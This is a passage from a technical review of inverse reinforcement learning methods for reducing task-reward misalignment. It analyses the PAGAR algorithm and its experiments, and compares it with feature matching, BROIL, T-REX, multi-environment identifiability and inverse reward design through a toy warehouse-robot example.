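$$P(s_6)=(1-p)+\tfrac{31}{125}\,p=1-\tfrac{94}{125}\,p\ \ge\ \tfrac12\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\le\tfrac{125}{188}\approx0.665$$

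The preprint's upper limit of 125/178 is therefore wrong. At that value, the robot reaches s₆ on only 47% of runs.

The candidate rewards give ω in s₂ and 1 − ω in s₆, where ω is between 0 and 1. Zhou and Li use the maximum-entropy measure of fit here, so the values of δ aren't comparable with those for the parcel robot. The best fit is about 2.8, at ω = 1. This candidate gives reward only in s₂, so its optimal policy always chooses a₂ and reaches s₆ less than a quarter of the time.

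When δ is close to 2.8, the minimax policy makes the same mistake. As δ falls, the policy chooses a₂ less often, and it succeeds for any δ below 1.1.

A rough calculation that ignores discounting and the time limit suggests why. Choosing a₂ gives an average of 1.25 steps in s₂ and a 25% chance of reaching s₆, while choosing a₁ gives no steps in s₂ and always reaches s₆. A policy that chooses a₂ with probability p therefore has a regret of 1.25(1 − p) under the reward that pays only for s₂, and 0.75p under the reward that pays only for s₆. If the candidate set includes the whole family, these two rewards are the worst cases. The worst regret is then smallest where the two regrets are equal, at p = 0.625, which is inside the successful range.

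The example shows that hedging can succeed where any single reward fails. Unless all policies tie, the best policy under any reward in the family either always chooses a₁ or always chooses a₂, and neither accomplishes the task. Theorems 1 to 3 don't explain this success because they assume an aligned candidate, and no reward in the family is aligned with this task.

Other features of the example make it weak evidence for the method. On the rough calculation, p falls to 0.665 only if the candidate set includes rewards with ω below about 0.06. The set then covers almost the whole family, so the demonstrations have ruled out very little. The result also depends on the units. If each step in s₂ counted double, the task and the demonstrations would be the same, but the minimax policy for the whole family would fail, because it would choose a₂ with probability 0.77 and reach s₆ on only about 42%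 of runs.

### Setting δ when the task is unknown

A tolerance that is too strict may exclude every aligned reward, and one that is too loose may include rewards that favour failure. The right value depends on which rewards are aligned, and the algorithm doesn't have that information.

In practice, Zhou and Li treat the tolerance as adjustable. For the version with ranks, they suggest starting with a small k and changing it according to how well the learned policy performs. They also suggest keeping k no larger than the number of acceptable policies, since no policy can do well under every conceivable reward.

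They offer a more theoretical guide in Proposition 8. Let r\* be the reward with the best fit and δ\* its fit. The proposition assumes that r\* is aligned and that r\* and its optimal policy are in equilibrium, so that neither the reward learner nor the policy learner can gain by changing its choice. The minimax policy is then acceptable if

$$\delta^*-\delta\ \le\ \max_\pi U_{r^*}(\pi)-\overline U_{r^*}$$

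The reasoning resembles that of Theorem 3. The optimal policy under r\* has regret of at most δ\* − δ under every candidate reward, so the minimax policy's worst regret is no larger. The minimax policy's utility under r\* is therefore at or above the upper threshold. Zhou and Li conclude that a designer should set δ slightly below δ\*, by no more than the expected distance between the highest utility and the upper threshold.

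This guidance covers the case where ordinary IRL already works. If r\* is aligned, its optimal policy is acceptable and no other candidates are needed. The proposition shows that adding a few is harmless, but it doesn't help when r\* is misaligned, which is the reason for considering several rewards. For r1 and r4, the highest utility equals the upper threshold, so the proposition allows no reduction in δ. In Zhou and Li's own example, the policy succeeds only when δ is far below δ\*, although they read Theorem 3 as favouring a δ close to δ\*.

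The remaining option is to adjust the tolerance by trial, which requires someone to watch the robot and judge whether it has succeeded. These judgments add information about the task that the demonstrations don't contain. They are still a modest requirement, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, because recognising an acceptable policy is much easier than writing a reward function. Trial runs can also expose a bad tolerance fairly quickly. A robot that fails by patrolling on one run in six has an 84% chance of failing at least once in ten runs.

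However, the engineer can't tell from a failed trial whether δ should be stricter or looser. It must be stricter to exclude r2 in the original warehouse, where the robot sometimes patrols, but looser to include r4 in the blocked one, where the robot always patrols. The engineer can try both directions, but must retrain the robot for each new value of δ.

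## The PAGAR algorithm and its experimental results

With four policies and four rewards, we can fill in a table of regrets and read off the minimax policy. We can't do this when the policy and the reward are both neural networks. PAGAR (Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward), which Zhou and Li introduced in their 2023 preprint, instead searches for the minimax policy by trial and error. It trains two policies, called the protagonist and the antagonist, together with a reward function, and keeps the protagonist at the end.

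### The training loop

In the 2024 version, Zhou and Li repeat these steps:

1. Run both policies in the environment and record what happens.
2. Train the antagonist on its own runs to collect more of the current reward.
3. Train the protagonist on the same reward, using its own runs and the antagonist's.
4. Change the reward to widen the antagonist's lead over the protagonist, with a penalty if the reward fits the demonstrations worse than δ allows.
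5. Adjust the weight of the penalty.

Both policies learn through PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. To learn from the antagonist's runs, the protagonist weights each recorded action by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, $\pi_P(a\mid s)/\pi_A(a\mid s)$, and PPO limits the benefit of moving this ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2. For example, if the antagonist takes a good action 50% of the time and the protagonist takes it 70% of the time, the ratio is 1.4 but counts as 1.2, so this part of the training does not push the protagonist to take the action more often.

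The reward update in step 4 is

$$\min_r\; J_{\text{PAGAR}}(r)+\lambda\,\big(\delta-J(r)\big)$$

Here J(r) is the fit, λ is the weight of the penalty, and $J_{\text{PAGAR}}$ estimates $U_r(\pi_P)-U_r(\pi_A)$, so lowering it widens the antagonist's lead over the protagonist. Suppose that in some state the antagonist turns left 80% of the time and the protagonist 40%. That state contributes $0.4\,r(\text{right})-0.4\,r(\text{left})$ to the estimate. The update therefore raises the reward for turning left and lowers the reward for turning right, unless the penalty outweighs the change.

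### Where the loop departs from the theory

Averaged over enough data, the probability ratios correctly reweight the antagonist's actions in a state to match the protagonist's, but almost everything else in the loop is an approximation.

Regret compares the protagonist with the best policy under the current reward, but the antagonist is only partly trained, so its lead over the protagonist underestimates the regret. Rewards also appear to fit the demonstrations better than they do, because the algorithm measures fit against the antagonist too. Suppose the parcel robot's antagonist has not yet discovered Patrol and follows Expert's route, which gets 8 under r2. Shortcut's regret then appears to be 8 instead of 10, and r2 appears to fit perfectly even though the expert's regret is 2.

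The antagonist's lead is also hard to measure. Zhou and Li found that subtracting one estimated utility from the other gave very noisy results, so they derived two substitutes. The first comes from this bound in their Theorem 4:

$$\Big|U_r(\pi_P)-U_r(\pi_A)-\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi_P}\big[\Delta A(s_t)\big]\Big|\le\frac{2\alpha\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

An action's advantage in a state is how much better it is than the antagonist's usual behaviour there, counting later consequences and the bonus for randomness. ΔA(s) is the protagonist's average advantage in state s minus the antagonist's. ε is the largest absolute advantage, and α is the largest distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state.

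The bound is correct but very loose. With the discount factor from the experiments, γ = 0.99, and with α = 0.1 and ε = 1, it allows an error of 1,980. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, two utilities can differ by at most 200, so the bound is informative only if α is below about 0.01, which means the two policies are almost identical.

The algorithm also uses an action's reward in place of its advantage, which is a more serious approximation. The two are equal for the ideal AIRL reward, the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, because that reward already accounts for what happens later. They generally differ for other rewards. Suppose the policies differ in only one state, where the antagonist enters an aisle that leads to a 10-point delivery three steps later and the protagonist enters an aisle that leads nowhere. Without discounting, the antagonist's true lead is 10. But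 entering either aisle has a reward of 0, so the estimated lead is 0 apart from a correction term. An appendix adds two more loss terms, one of which compares total rewards and therefore includes the missed delivery.

Alternating between policy and reward updates can also fail to converge. In the blocked warehouse with r1, r3 and r4 as candidates, the minimax policy takes the shortcut on two thirds of its runs. If each side instead makes its best reply in turn, they cycle. When the robot takes the shortcut, the reward search picks r3. The robot then switches to patrolling, the search picks r1, and the robot goes back to the shortcut. PAGAR makes small updates instead of complete switches, which should dampen the swings but doesn't by itself guarantee convergence. Chen, Zou and colleagues note in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* that IRL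 methods that alternate in this way are often unstable, though this remark is about adversarial IRL in general and is not a test of PAGAR.

### Maze experiments

The experiments closest to the theory use MiniGrid, a collection of small grid mazes. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a target. In SimpleCrossing, it has to find the gap in a wall. The layout changes on every run, and the agent sees only a small area in front of it. According to Zhou and Li's conference slides, the human demonstrator could see the whole maze, so the demonstrations reflect information that the agent lacks.

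Zhou and Li combined PAGAR with two existing methods, GAIL and VAIL, and compared each combination with that method alone. VAIL is a version of GAIL that limits how much information the discriminator can extract from each state and action. Zhou and Li also compared the results with IQ-Learn, which learns the values of actions directly and has no explicit reward for PAGAR to modify.

In the reported experiments with 10 demonstrations, whose average return was 0.92 in DoorKey and 0.93 in SimpleCrossing, PAGAR learned high-performing policies from relatively few environment steps. The experiment with a single demonstration compared only PAGAR-VAIL and VAIL, and PAGAR-VAIL needed significantly fewer steps. The paper presents these results as learning curves and gives no final scores in the text. Another test changed the form of the discriminator's output in GAIL, which changes the class of possible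 rewards. PAGAR-GAIL needed fewer samples than GAIL with both forms.

For the transfer test, they recorded 10 demonstrations in a SimpleCrossing maze with one wall. The algorithms then had to learn in SimpleCrossing mazes with two or three walls and in FourRooms, which has a different layout. They report that PAGAR outperformed the baselines, but the results they cite cover only the two new SimpleCrossing mazes, which may be a slip. They call the setting "zero-shot" because there were no demonstrations from the new mazes. However, every algorithm practised in the new maze and kept updating its reward there, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when an engineer uses a finished reward in a new warehouse.

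The mazes are still the most relevant evidence for PAGAR. An agent earns a positive return only if it reaches the target, so a higher return means it succeeds more often or gets there faster. The mazes are also where Zhou and Li consistently set a tolerance, $\delta$, instead of leaving it at the optimum. They used 1.2 for PAGAR-GAIL and 0.8 for PAGAR-VAIL. The tolerance is an upper limit on a loss, so a lower value is stricter. The penalty weight starts at 1,000, and the algorithm multiplies it by $e^{\text{loss}-\delta}$ after every iteration.

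The width of the resulting candidate sets is hard to determine. If the loss is the usual sum of two logarithmic terms, a discriminator that can only guess has a loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. Once the antagonist behaves much like the expert, no discriminator can do much better than guess, so no reward meets either limit and the penalty keeps growing. If the code averages the two terms instead, guessing has a loss of about 0.69, which meets both limits. The published pseudocode doesn't settle the question, because it adds δ to the loss for GAIL and subtracts it for VAIL. Either way, the limit depends on how well the current antagonist imitates the expert, whereas the theorems use a fixed tolerance.

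### Simulated walking and running

The other experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the agent controls the joints of simple bodies. Zhou and Li first combined PAGAR with f-IRL, which learns a reward by matching how often the expert visits each state, and tested it on the Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah bodies. With PAGAR, f-IRL needed fewer iterations to reach the same performance as it did alone, and the difference was clearest on Ant and Walker2d.

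Other experiments combined PAGAR with GAIL and VAIL on five tasks, using 100 demonstrations for HalfCheetah and Hopper and 10 for each of the others. Final performance was again similar to the baselines', but on HalfCheetah PAGAR needed only half as many iterations. The comparison with IQ-Learn is garbled, because the paper says that IQ-Learn does badly on Walker2d and then that it beats every other method by a large margin on an unnamed task.

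PAGAR runs two policies in every iteration, while GAIL runs one, so needing half as many iterations may not mean needing half as much experience. Each iteration collects 2,048 steps. If the 2,048 steps are counted per policy, PAGAR collects 4,096 per iteration and would use as many environment steps as GAIL in half the iterations.

These results also provide little evidence about the value of a wider candidate set. Zhou and Li left δ at its optimum for every combination of PAGAR with GAIL or VAIL on these tasks except PAGAR-VAIL on HalfCheetah, so the intended candidate set contains only the best-fitting rewards. They implemented this by fixing the penalty weight at 1,000, which means one unit of lost fit cancels a 1,000-unit gain in the antagonist's estimated lead. According to their Proposition 7, if margin-based IRL reaches an equilibrium, PAGAR with this setting gives the same policy,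 so the similar final scores are unsurprising.

The faster learning needs another explanation, which may be that the protagonist learns from the antagonist's runs as well as its own. An experimenter could test this by giving GAIL a second policy and the same additional runs, but no adversarial reward. Zhou and Li don't report such a comparison. The looser tolerance probably isn't the main cause, because both the GAIL and VAIL versions learned faster in their HalfCheetah results, and only the VAIL version had a looser tolerance.

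### Offline results

In offline learning, the agent can't practise in the environment and has to learn from a fixed dataset. Zhou and Li used expert recordings from D4RL, a public collection of such datasets, together with recordings of random behaviour. They compared an offline imitation method called RECOIL with a version that includes PAGAR, and averaged the scores over 4 random seeds:

| Body | RECOIL | PAGAR-RECOIL | Difference |
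|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.87 ± 2.69 | 111.16 ± 0.51 | 4.29 |
| HalfCheetah | 80.84 ± 17.62 | 92.94 ± 0.10 | 12.10 |
| Walker2d | 108.40 ± 0.04 | 108.40 ± 0.12 | 0 |
| Ant | 113.34 ± 2.78 | 121 ± 5.86 | 7.66 |

PAGAR-RECOIL scores higher than RECOIL on three bodies and matches it on the fourth. The largest difference, on HalfCheetah, is also the least certain, because RECOIL's results vary widely between seeds. Three runs at about 89.6 and one at 54.4 would give RECOIL's mean and spread, so a single bad run could account for most of the gap. If the ± values are standard deviations, Welch's t-test, which compares two averages, gives p-values of about 0.05 for Hopper, 0.07 for Ant and 0.26 for HalfCheetah. If they are standard errors, the evidence is weaker. PAGAR-RECOIL's much smaller spread on HalfCheetah may be the more interesting result, but four seeds are too few to establish it.

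The offline version is also a different algorithm. It has no tolerance δ and adds a PAGAR term, with a fixed weight of 0.001, to RECOIL's loss. Zhou and Li describe this term as heuristic, and the printed formula contains a mistake. It multiplies rewards in the expert data by the larger of 0 and $\pi_P/\pi_A$, and rewards in the rest of the data by the smaller. A ratio of probabilities is never negative, so the second part is always zero. They may have meant to subtract 1 from the ratio first. As printed, the term only lowers the reward for the expert's actions, most strongly where the protagonist is more likely than the antagonist to take them. The new version also learns an explicit reward and trains two policies, while RECOIL does neither, so we can't attribute the gains to the minimax objective.

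### Return does not measure alignment

All these experiments score the final policy by the environment's own reward, and none checks whether the learned reward is task-aligned. In the original warehouse, even a robot trained on r3 would get a perfect score by this measure.

This matters less for PAGAR than for an ordinary IRL method, because PAGAR is designed to produce an acceptable policy, and the reward can be discarded afterwards. But Zhou and Li don't specify which policies are acceptable on the MuJoCo tasks. The expert demonstrations for Hopper have an average return of 3,586, and without a threshold for success we can't tell whether a policy with a return of 3,000 has accomplished the task. A higher return in these experiments is evidence of better imitation or faster learning, but it doesn't show that the baselines failed because of misaligned rewards or that PAGAR corrected them.

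### Later work

Zhou and Li presented the PAGAR paper at NeurIPS 2024. As of October 2026, searches by title, code and published reviews had found no independent replication or direct successor. The searches were not exhaustive and may have missed later papers that used PAGAR as a baseline.

A replication would take fairly little effort and computing power, because Zhou and Li have released their code and ran all their experiments on a desktop computer with a GeForce GTX 1050 Ti, a modest graphics card even then. The most useful new experiment would be to train PAGAR on the mazes with a range of tolerances, including the optimum, and give the baselines the same total number of environment steps.

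## Other ways to reduce task-reward misalignment

Many rewards can fit the same demonstrations, and PAGAR is one of several ways to deal with this. Some methods look for a policy that does reasonably well whichever of those rewards is right. This needs no further input from the operator, but a bad reward that is still under consideration can distort the policy. Other methods rule rewards out by gathering more information, such as a comparison between two runs or a demonstration in a different environment. If that information is wrong, it can rule out the good reward instead of the bad one.

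### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng hedge over every reward that is a weighted sum of listed features. Let μ(π) be a policy's expected feature totals, which for the parcel robot are deliveries and path steps. Expert's totals are (1, 8). If a reward r has weights w, then a policy's utility is w · μ(π), and

$$|U_r(\pi)-U_r(\pi_E)|=|w\cdot(\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E))|\le\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\rVert$$

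The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which an inner product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. If the learner's totals equal the expert's, the right side is zero, so the learner earns what the expert earns under all of these rewards. If the totals nearly match, the loss is small. For example, a robot that follows Expert on 95% of runs and patrols on the rest has totals of (0.95, 8.1), about 0.11 away from Expert's. Under r1, the bound on its loss is 1.1, and the actual loss is 0.5.

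This can also guarantee success at the task if an aligned reward exists, even if the algorithm never finds it. Suppose the operator accepts any policy that delivers on at least 90% of runs. Then r1 is aligned, with a pass mark of 9, and Expert scores 10. Since r1's weights have length 10, every policy within 0.1 of Expert's totals scores at least 9 and is acceptable.

The simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two versions runs as follows on the parcel robot, starting from Idle:

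1. Expert's totals minus Idle's are (1, 8), so the algorithm tries a reward of 1 per delivery and 8 per path step. Patrol is the best policy, with 80 against Expert's 65.
2. The mixture of Idle and Patrol closest to Expert patrols on 80% of runs and has totals of (0, 8). The difference is now (1, 0), so the next reward pays only for deliveries. Expert and Shortcut tie, and we can suppose that training returns Shortcut.
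3. On the line between that mixture and Shortcut, the point closest to Expert is about (0.015, 7.88). The remaining difference makes a delivery worth 8 path steps. Expert is now the best policy and matches the recordings exactly, so the algorithm stops.

The last reward is misaligned because it ranks Patrol above Shortcut whenever a delivery is worth less than 10 path steps. This does no harm here, since the algorithm keeps only the policy.

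The guarantee assumes that the designer has listed every feature that matters, but Abbeel and Ng show that it weakens gradually if some are missing. For example, suppose the true reward also subtracts up to 0.02 per step for driving close to people, and the designer forgot this feature. With γ = 0.9, the learner's loss can exceed the bound by at most 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2. The guarantee also requires enough data. With two features, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, their formula gives about 7,000 recordings to keep the loss below 0.5 with 95% confidence, although fewer may be enough in practice.

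Feature matching fails when the robot can't match the expert's totals. With the marked path blocked, the mixture closest to (1, 8) patrols on 79% of runs and takes the shortcut on the rest. The robot keeps up its path steps by making fewer deliveries, because nothing in the method specifies which feature is the purpose. The result also depends on the units. If each delivery counted as 10, the closest mixture would patrol on 40% of runs.

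### The worst-case margin over the expert

The bound for feature matching holds in both directions. As Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, pointed out, the learner does almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". They proposed maximising the learner's lead over the expert under the least favourable reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w}\ \big[w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\big]$$

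The weights w can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the designer has to know which features are good and which are bad, but not how much each one matters. The best worst-case lead is never negative, because a learner can always get a lead of zero by copying the expert.

The lead can be positive if the expert is poor. Suppose an expert delivers on 80% of runs and averages 8 path steps, and the designer knows that deliveries are good and path steps are bad. Shortcut beats this expert on both features. Its smallest lead is 0.2, when all the weight is on deliveries. Feature matching would instead reproduce the expert's failed deliveries.

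Syed and Schapire tested both methods in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road:

| | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert, indifferent to collisions | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Worst-case margin | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert, aims for cars and grass | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
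| Feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Worst-case margin | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-case method with no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are the same, so the bad expert's demonstrations had no visible effect and the improvement came from the designer's knowledge of the signs. The fast expert's demonstrations led to more collisions. To avoid scoring below this expert on a reward for speed alone, the learner drives fast and hits another car every two seconds, whereas without an expert it slows down and hits nothing.

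Syed and Schapire suggest that a designer who is unsure of a feature's sign include both the feature and its negation. Any departure from the expert on that feature is then a loss under one of the two versions. If every feature is included both ways, the best worst-case lead over the expert is zero and the method mimics the expert, as feature matching does.

We can apply the same rule to the four parcel rewards, with r2 included. Each entry is a policy's utility minus Expert's:

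| | Expert | Shortcut | Patrol | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| r2 | 0 | −8 | 2 | −8 |
| r3 | 0 | −8 | −3 | −13 |
| r4 | 0 | −0.8 | −9.8 | −10.8 |
| **Worst margin** | 0 | −8 | −10 | −13 |

Expert is the best choice, and mixing doesn't help. Any patrolling or idling loses under r1, and any use of the shortcut loses under r2. Minimax regret, by contrast, has the robot patrol on one run in six once r2 is a candidate. The two rules differ because

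$$U_r(\pi)-U_r(\pi_E)=\text{Regret}(\pi_E,r)-\text{Regret}(\pi,r)$$

Under r2, Expert has a regret of 2. A robot using minimax regret starts patrolling to reduce this regret, while the margin rule counts only what the robot loses relative to the expert. If every candidate reward function fits the demonstrations perfectly, the expert has zero regret under all of them and the two rules are identical.

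The margin rule is therefore the safer choice when the expert is acceptable, the robot can copy the expert and some candidates are bad. It is less attractive when the expert is mediocre or the environment has changed. In the blocked warehouse, with r1, r3 and r4 as candidates, both rules choose Shortcut if the robot must pick a single policy. If it can mix policies, the best mixture under the margin rule delivers on only 49% of runs, compared with 67% under minimax regret. The margin rule still compares the robot with Expert's old score of 13 under r3, which no remaining policy can reach, and its best mixture patrols more to narrow that gap.

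### Trading average performance against bad cases

Worst-case rules give an unlikely reward as much influence as a likely one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that this makes robots overly cautious, and that optimising only the average makes them reckless. Their method, BROIL, starts from a probability for each reward, usually a posterior inferred from demonstrations, and maximises

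$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_r[\psi(\pi,r)]+(1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,r)]$$

Here ψ is the policy's utility, or its utility minus the expert's. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average of ψ over the worst outcomes, which are the worst 5% by probability when α = 0.95. The designer chooses λ, where 1 means considering only the overall average and 0 means considering only the worst outcomes.

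Suppose that in the blocked warehouse r1 has a probability of 90% and r3 has 10%. Shortcut's average utility is 9.5 and Patrol's is 1, so a robot that maximises the average always takes the shortcut. A robot that considers only the worst 5% of outcomes patrols on a third of its runs, since this guarantees a utility of 6.7 under either reward. The optimal behaviour switches between the two at λ = 0.37.

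The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the probabilities. Under the maximum-entropy model, 20 recordings of Expert made r3 about 600 times as probable as r4. If these are the only two candidates and they started out equally likely, Patrol's utility in the blocked warehouse averages almost 10 overall and 9.7 in the worst 5% of cases. Shortcut gets about 5 by both measures. The robot patrols whatever the value of λ, because r4 is too improbable to lower Patrol's worst-case average much. Minimax regret ignores these probabilities, so it would still give r4 full weight.

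The choice of ψ can matter as much as λ. In one of Brown and colleagues' tests, a single demonstration stays on white squares and avoids red ones, which doesn't show how bad red is. A fully cautious robot avoids red entirely if its performance is measured relative to the demonstrator's. If only its own utility counts, an equally cautious robot cuts through a red square, because white squares might also be bad and the short route crosses fewer of them.

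"Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning" reports that BROIL beat both maximum-entropy IRL and a worst-case method derived from Syed and Schapire's on average and tail performance. However, the paper measures both kinds of performance over the same posterior that BROIL optimises over, so the test gives little evidence about how BROIL performs when the posterior is wrong. The paper states that the method does not guarantee safety.

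With known transition probabilities, BROIL is a linear program, and it solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Obtaining the posterior can be much harder, because standard Bayesian IRL requires solving a reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the optimisation to continuous states and actions and unknown transition probabilities.

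### One useful comparison

The alternative to hedging is to find out more. Consider again the rewards that pay w per delivery and 1 per path step. The recordings of Expert are a perfect fit for every w from 2 upwards, but the reward is aligned only when w exceeds 10. Suppose we ask the operator to compare two runs:

| Operator's answer | What it requires | Fitting weights it rules out |
|---|---|---|
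| Expert is better than Patrol | w > 2 | Only w = 2 |
| Shortcut is better than Idle | w > 0 | None |
| Shortcut is better than Patrol | w > 10 | All from 2 to 10 |

The last comparison removes every misaligned weight and keeps every aligned one, which even a thousand answers to the first two questions would not do. It works because it compares an acceptable policy that appears in no recording with an unacceptable policy that earns many path steps.

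The comparison also helps with hedging. In the blocked warehouse with r1, r3 and r4 as candidates, it eliminates r3. Shortcut has no regret under r1 or r4, so under minimax regret the robot now delivers every parcel, whereas before it patrolled on a third of its runs.

A wrong answer can do more damage than no answer. If a tired operator mistakenly says that Patrol is better than Shortcut, only weights below 10 remain and all of them are misaligned. It is therefore better to treat answers as evidence than as strict rules. T-REX, a 2019 method by Brown, Goo and colleagues, does this with ranked demonstrations. It trains a reward network so that the better run in each pair tends to get the higher total, using the model

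$$P(\text{Shortcut preferred to Patrol})=\frac{e^{U_r(\text{Shortcut})}}{e^{U_r(\text{Shortcut})}+e^{U_r(\text{Patrol})}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{10-w}}$$

This probability is 0.7% for w = 5, 50% for w = 10 and 99% for w = 15, so the answer makes higher weights more likely without ruling out any value. T-REX can learn from poor demonstrations as long as their ranking is right. In experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, it often learned policies that outscored the best demonstration.

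T-REX assumes that whatever makes runs better within the ranked set will keep doing so beyond it, which may not hold. For example, every w above 2 agrees with the ranking Expert, Patrol, Idle, so those three runs would not rule out r3. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that ranking methods don't guarantee recovery of the true reward. This is only a minor weakness for alignment, since the reward function only needs to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones.

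### Several environments or experts

Operators can also answer such questions by demonstration, for example by taking the shortcut across the open floor when a pallet blocks the marked path. If the pallet blocks the open floor instead, the operator follows the marked path as before and we learn nothing.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much an experimenter could learn by choosing the environments. They separate differences in how we write a reward, such as its scale, from differences that some environment would reveal. Constant rewards are a special case, because they remain consistent with any behaviour. For an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state, their procedure finds everything else to any desired precision:

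1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and repeating it with the losers finds the worst.
2. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best state otherwise.
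3. Adjust α for each state by binary search until the agent is indifferent. If this happens at α = 0.3, the state's reward is 70% of the way from the worst to the best.

One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and a precision of about 1%, roughly 21 environments are enough. The procedure assumes that the experimenter can connect any state to any other, which Amin and Singh consider unrealistic. If only certain environments are available, Amin and Singh pick the one guaranteed to shrink the set of possible rewards the most. They prove that this strategy needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible one.

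Their simulations used 10 × 10 mazes with rewards between 0 and 10. With a single maze, the largest error in any state averaged more than 5, even for the best of many combinations of maze and settings. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks, with the aim of acting well in new ones.

Often nobody can design the environments, but recordings already exist from two of them. Cao and colleagues' identification result for maximum-entropy experts covers this case, as well as experts who differ only in their discount factors. Rolland and colleagues turned their condition into one that a computer can check. By Cao and colleagues' formula, each environment gives an expression for the same reward:

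$$r=\lambda\log\pi_1+v_1-\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[v_1]=\lambda\log\pi_2+v_2-\gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[v_2]$$

The policies and transition probabilities are known, so the only unknowns are the values of $v_1$ and $v_2$ in each state. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 linear equations in 200 unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so the matrix of coefficients has rank at most 199. The equations identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 199. In one of Rolland and colleagues' tests, a grid of 100 squares met this condition when the two environments differed only in how often the agent slipped.

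The condition always fails if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent. However many experts we watch, we can never tell whether the reward includes an extra 5 on every rainy day. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot can't influence the rain, because every policy gets the same bonus. It would matter for something like congestion if the robot could cause it but the experts couldn't affect it.

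An engineer therefore doesn't usually need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues also prove that a weaker condition is enough to reuse a reward in a new environment. If an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward than the earlier experts did, every reward that fits the earlier experts gives an optimal policy there. In a grid with random wind, four experts were enough to meet this condition for new wind patterns, although the reward remained ambiguous. In a model of a firm's investments with 400 states, two experts gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed for identification, but the learned reward still predicted the expert's behaviour in a third environment. Restricting the reward to three known features identified it exactly.

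These results assume exact knowledge of the experts' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2024 that the rank condition can't guarantee transfer when the algorithm has only a finite set of demonstrations. Two nearly identical environments can meet the condition and still be almost useless. For example, if 0.01 × v equals the difference between two log-probabilities, an error of 0.05 in that difference changes v by 5. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with one based on the angles between the sets of rewards that the environments leave open. They guarantee transfer to any new environment if the experts' environments differ enough, and to small changes in the environment if there is only one expert. Villin and colleagues' 2026 method for choosing environments, mentioned earlier, continues the line of work that Amin and Singh began.

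Extra environments don't help if the demonstrator's own reward is misaligned. An expert who is maximising r3 will patrol when the path is blocked, so the new recording will only confirm r3.

### The designer's own reward as evidence

Sometimes a designer has written a reward function, but it may be wrong outside the situations they had in mind. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats such a reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they are working on:

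$$P(\tilde r\mid r)\propto e^{\beta\,U_r(\pi_{\tilde r})}$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the written reward, r is the true reward, $\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the policy that training on $\tilde r$ produces in the original environment, and β reflects how careful the designer is.

Suppose a designer tests r3 in the original warehouse, sees the robot follow Expert's route and is satisfied. Training on r4 would have produced the same behaviour, so the choice of r3 says little about which of the two is right. If r1 to r4 are the only options, start out equally likely and β is 1, the posterior probabilities are:

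| r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 8% | 37% | 29% |

This assumes that a robot trained on r1 picks Expert or Shortcut with equal probability. When the path is blocked, Shortcut's average utility under this posterior is 7.3 and Patrol's is 4.8, so the robot delivers the parcel. A robot that took r3 literally would patrol.

The method needs better alternatives in the candidate set and a reasonable model of the designer. If the designer considered blocked paths and chose r3 deliberately, the algorithm discards useful information. It can also be too cautious when combined with worst-case planning. Brown and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava. They suggest using the posterior from inverse reward design in BROIL, which lets the designer choose how cautious to be.

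*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the designer's written reward and learns a correction to it from human preference comparisons. This makes sense when the written reward is mostly right, because people then only have to correct its mistakes.

### Rules about the task

Operators often know rules they can state directly, such as that path steps should never make up for a missing parcel. Zhou and Li count their earlier work among the methods that use information beyond demonstrations. In one of their 2022 papers, the designer writes the reward as a short program with some numbers left blank and can add constraints on those numbers. The algorithm then learns these numbers from demonstrations.

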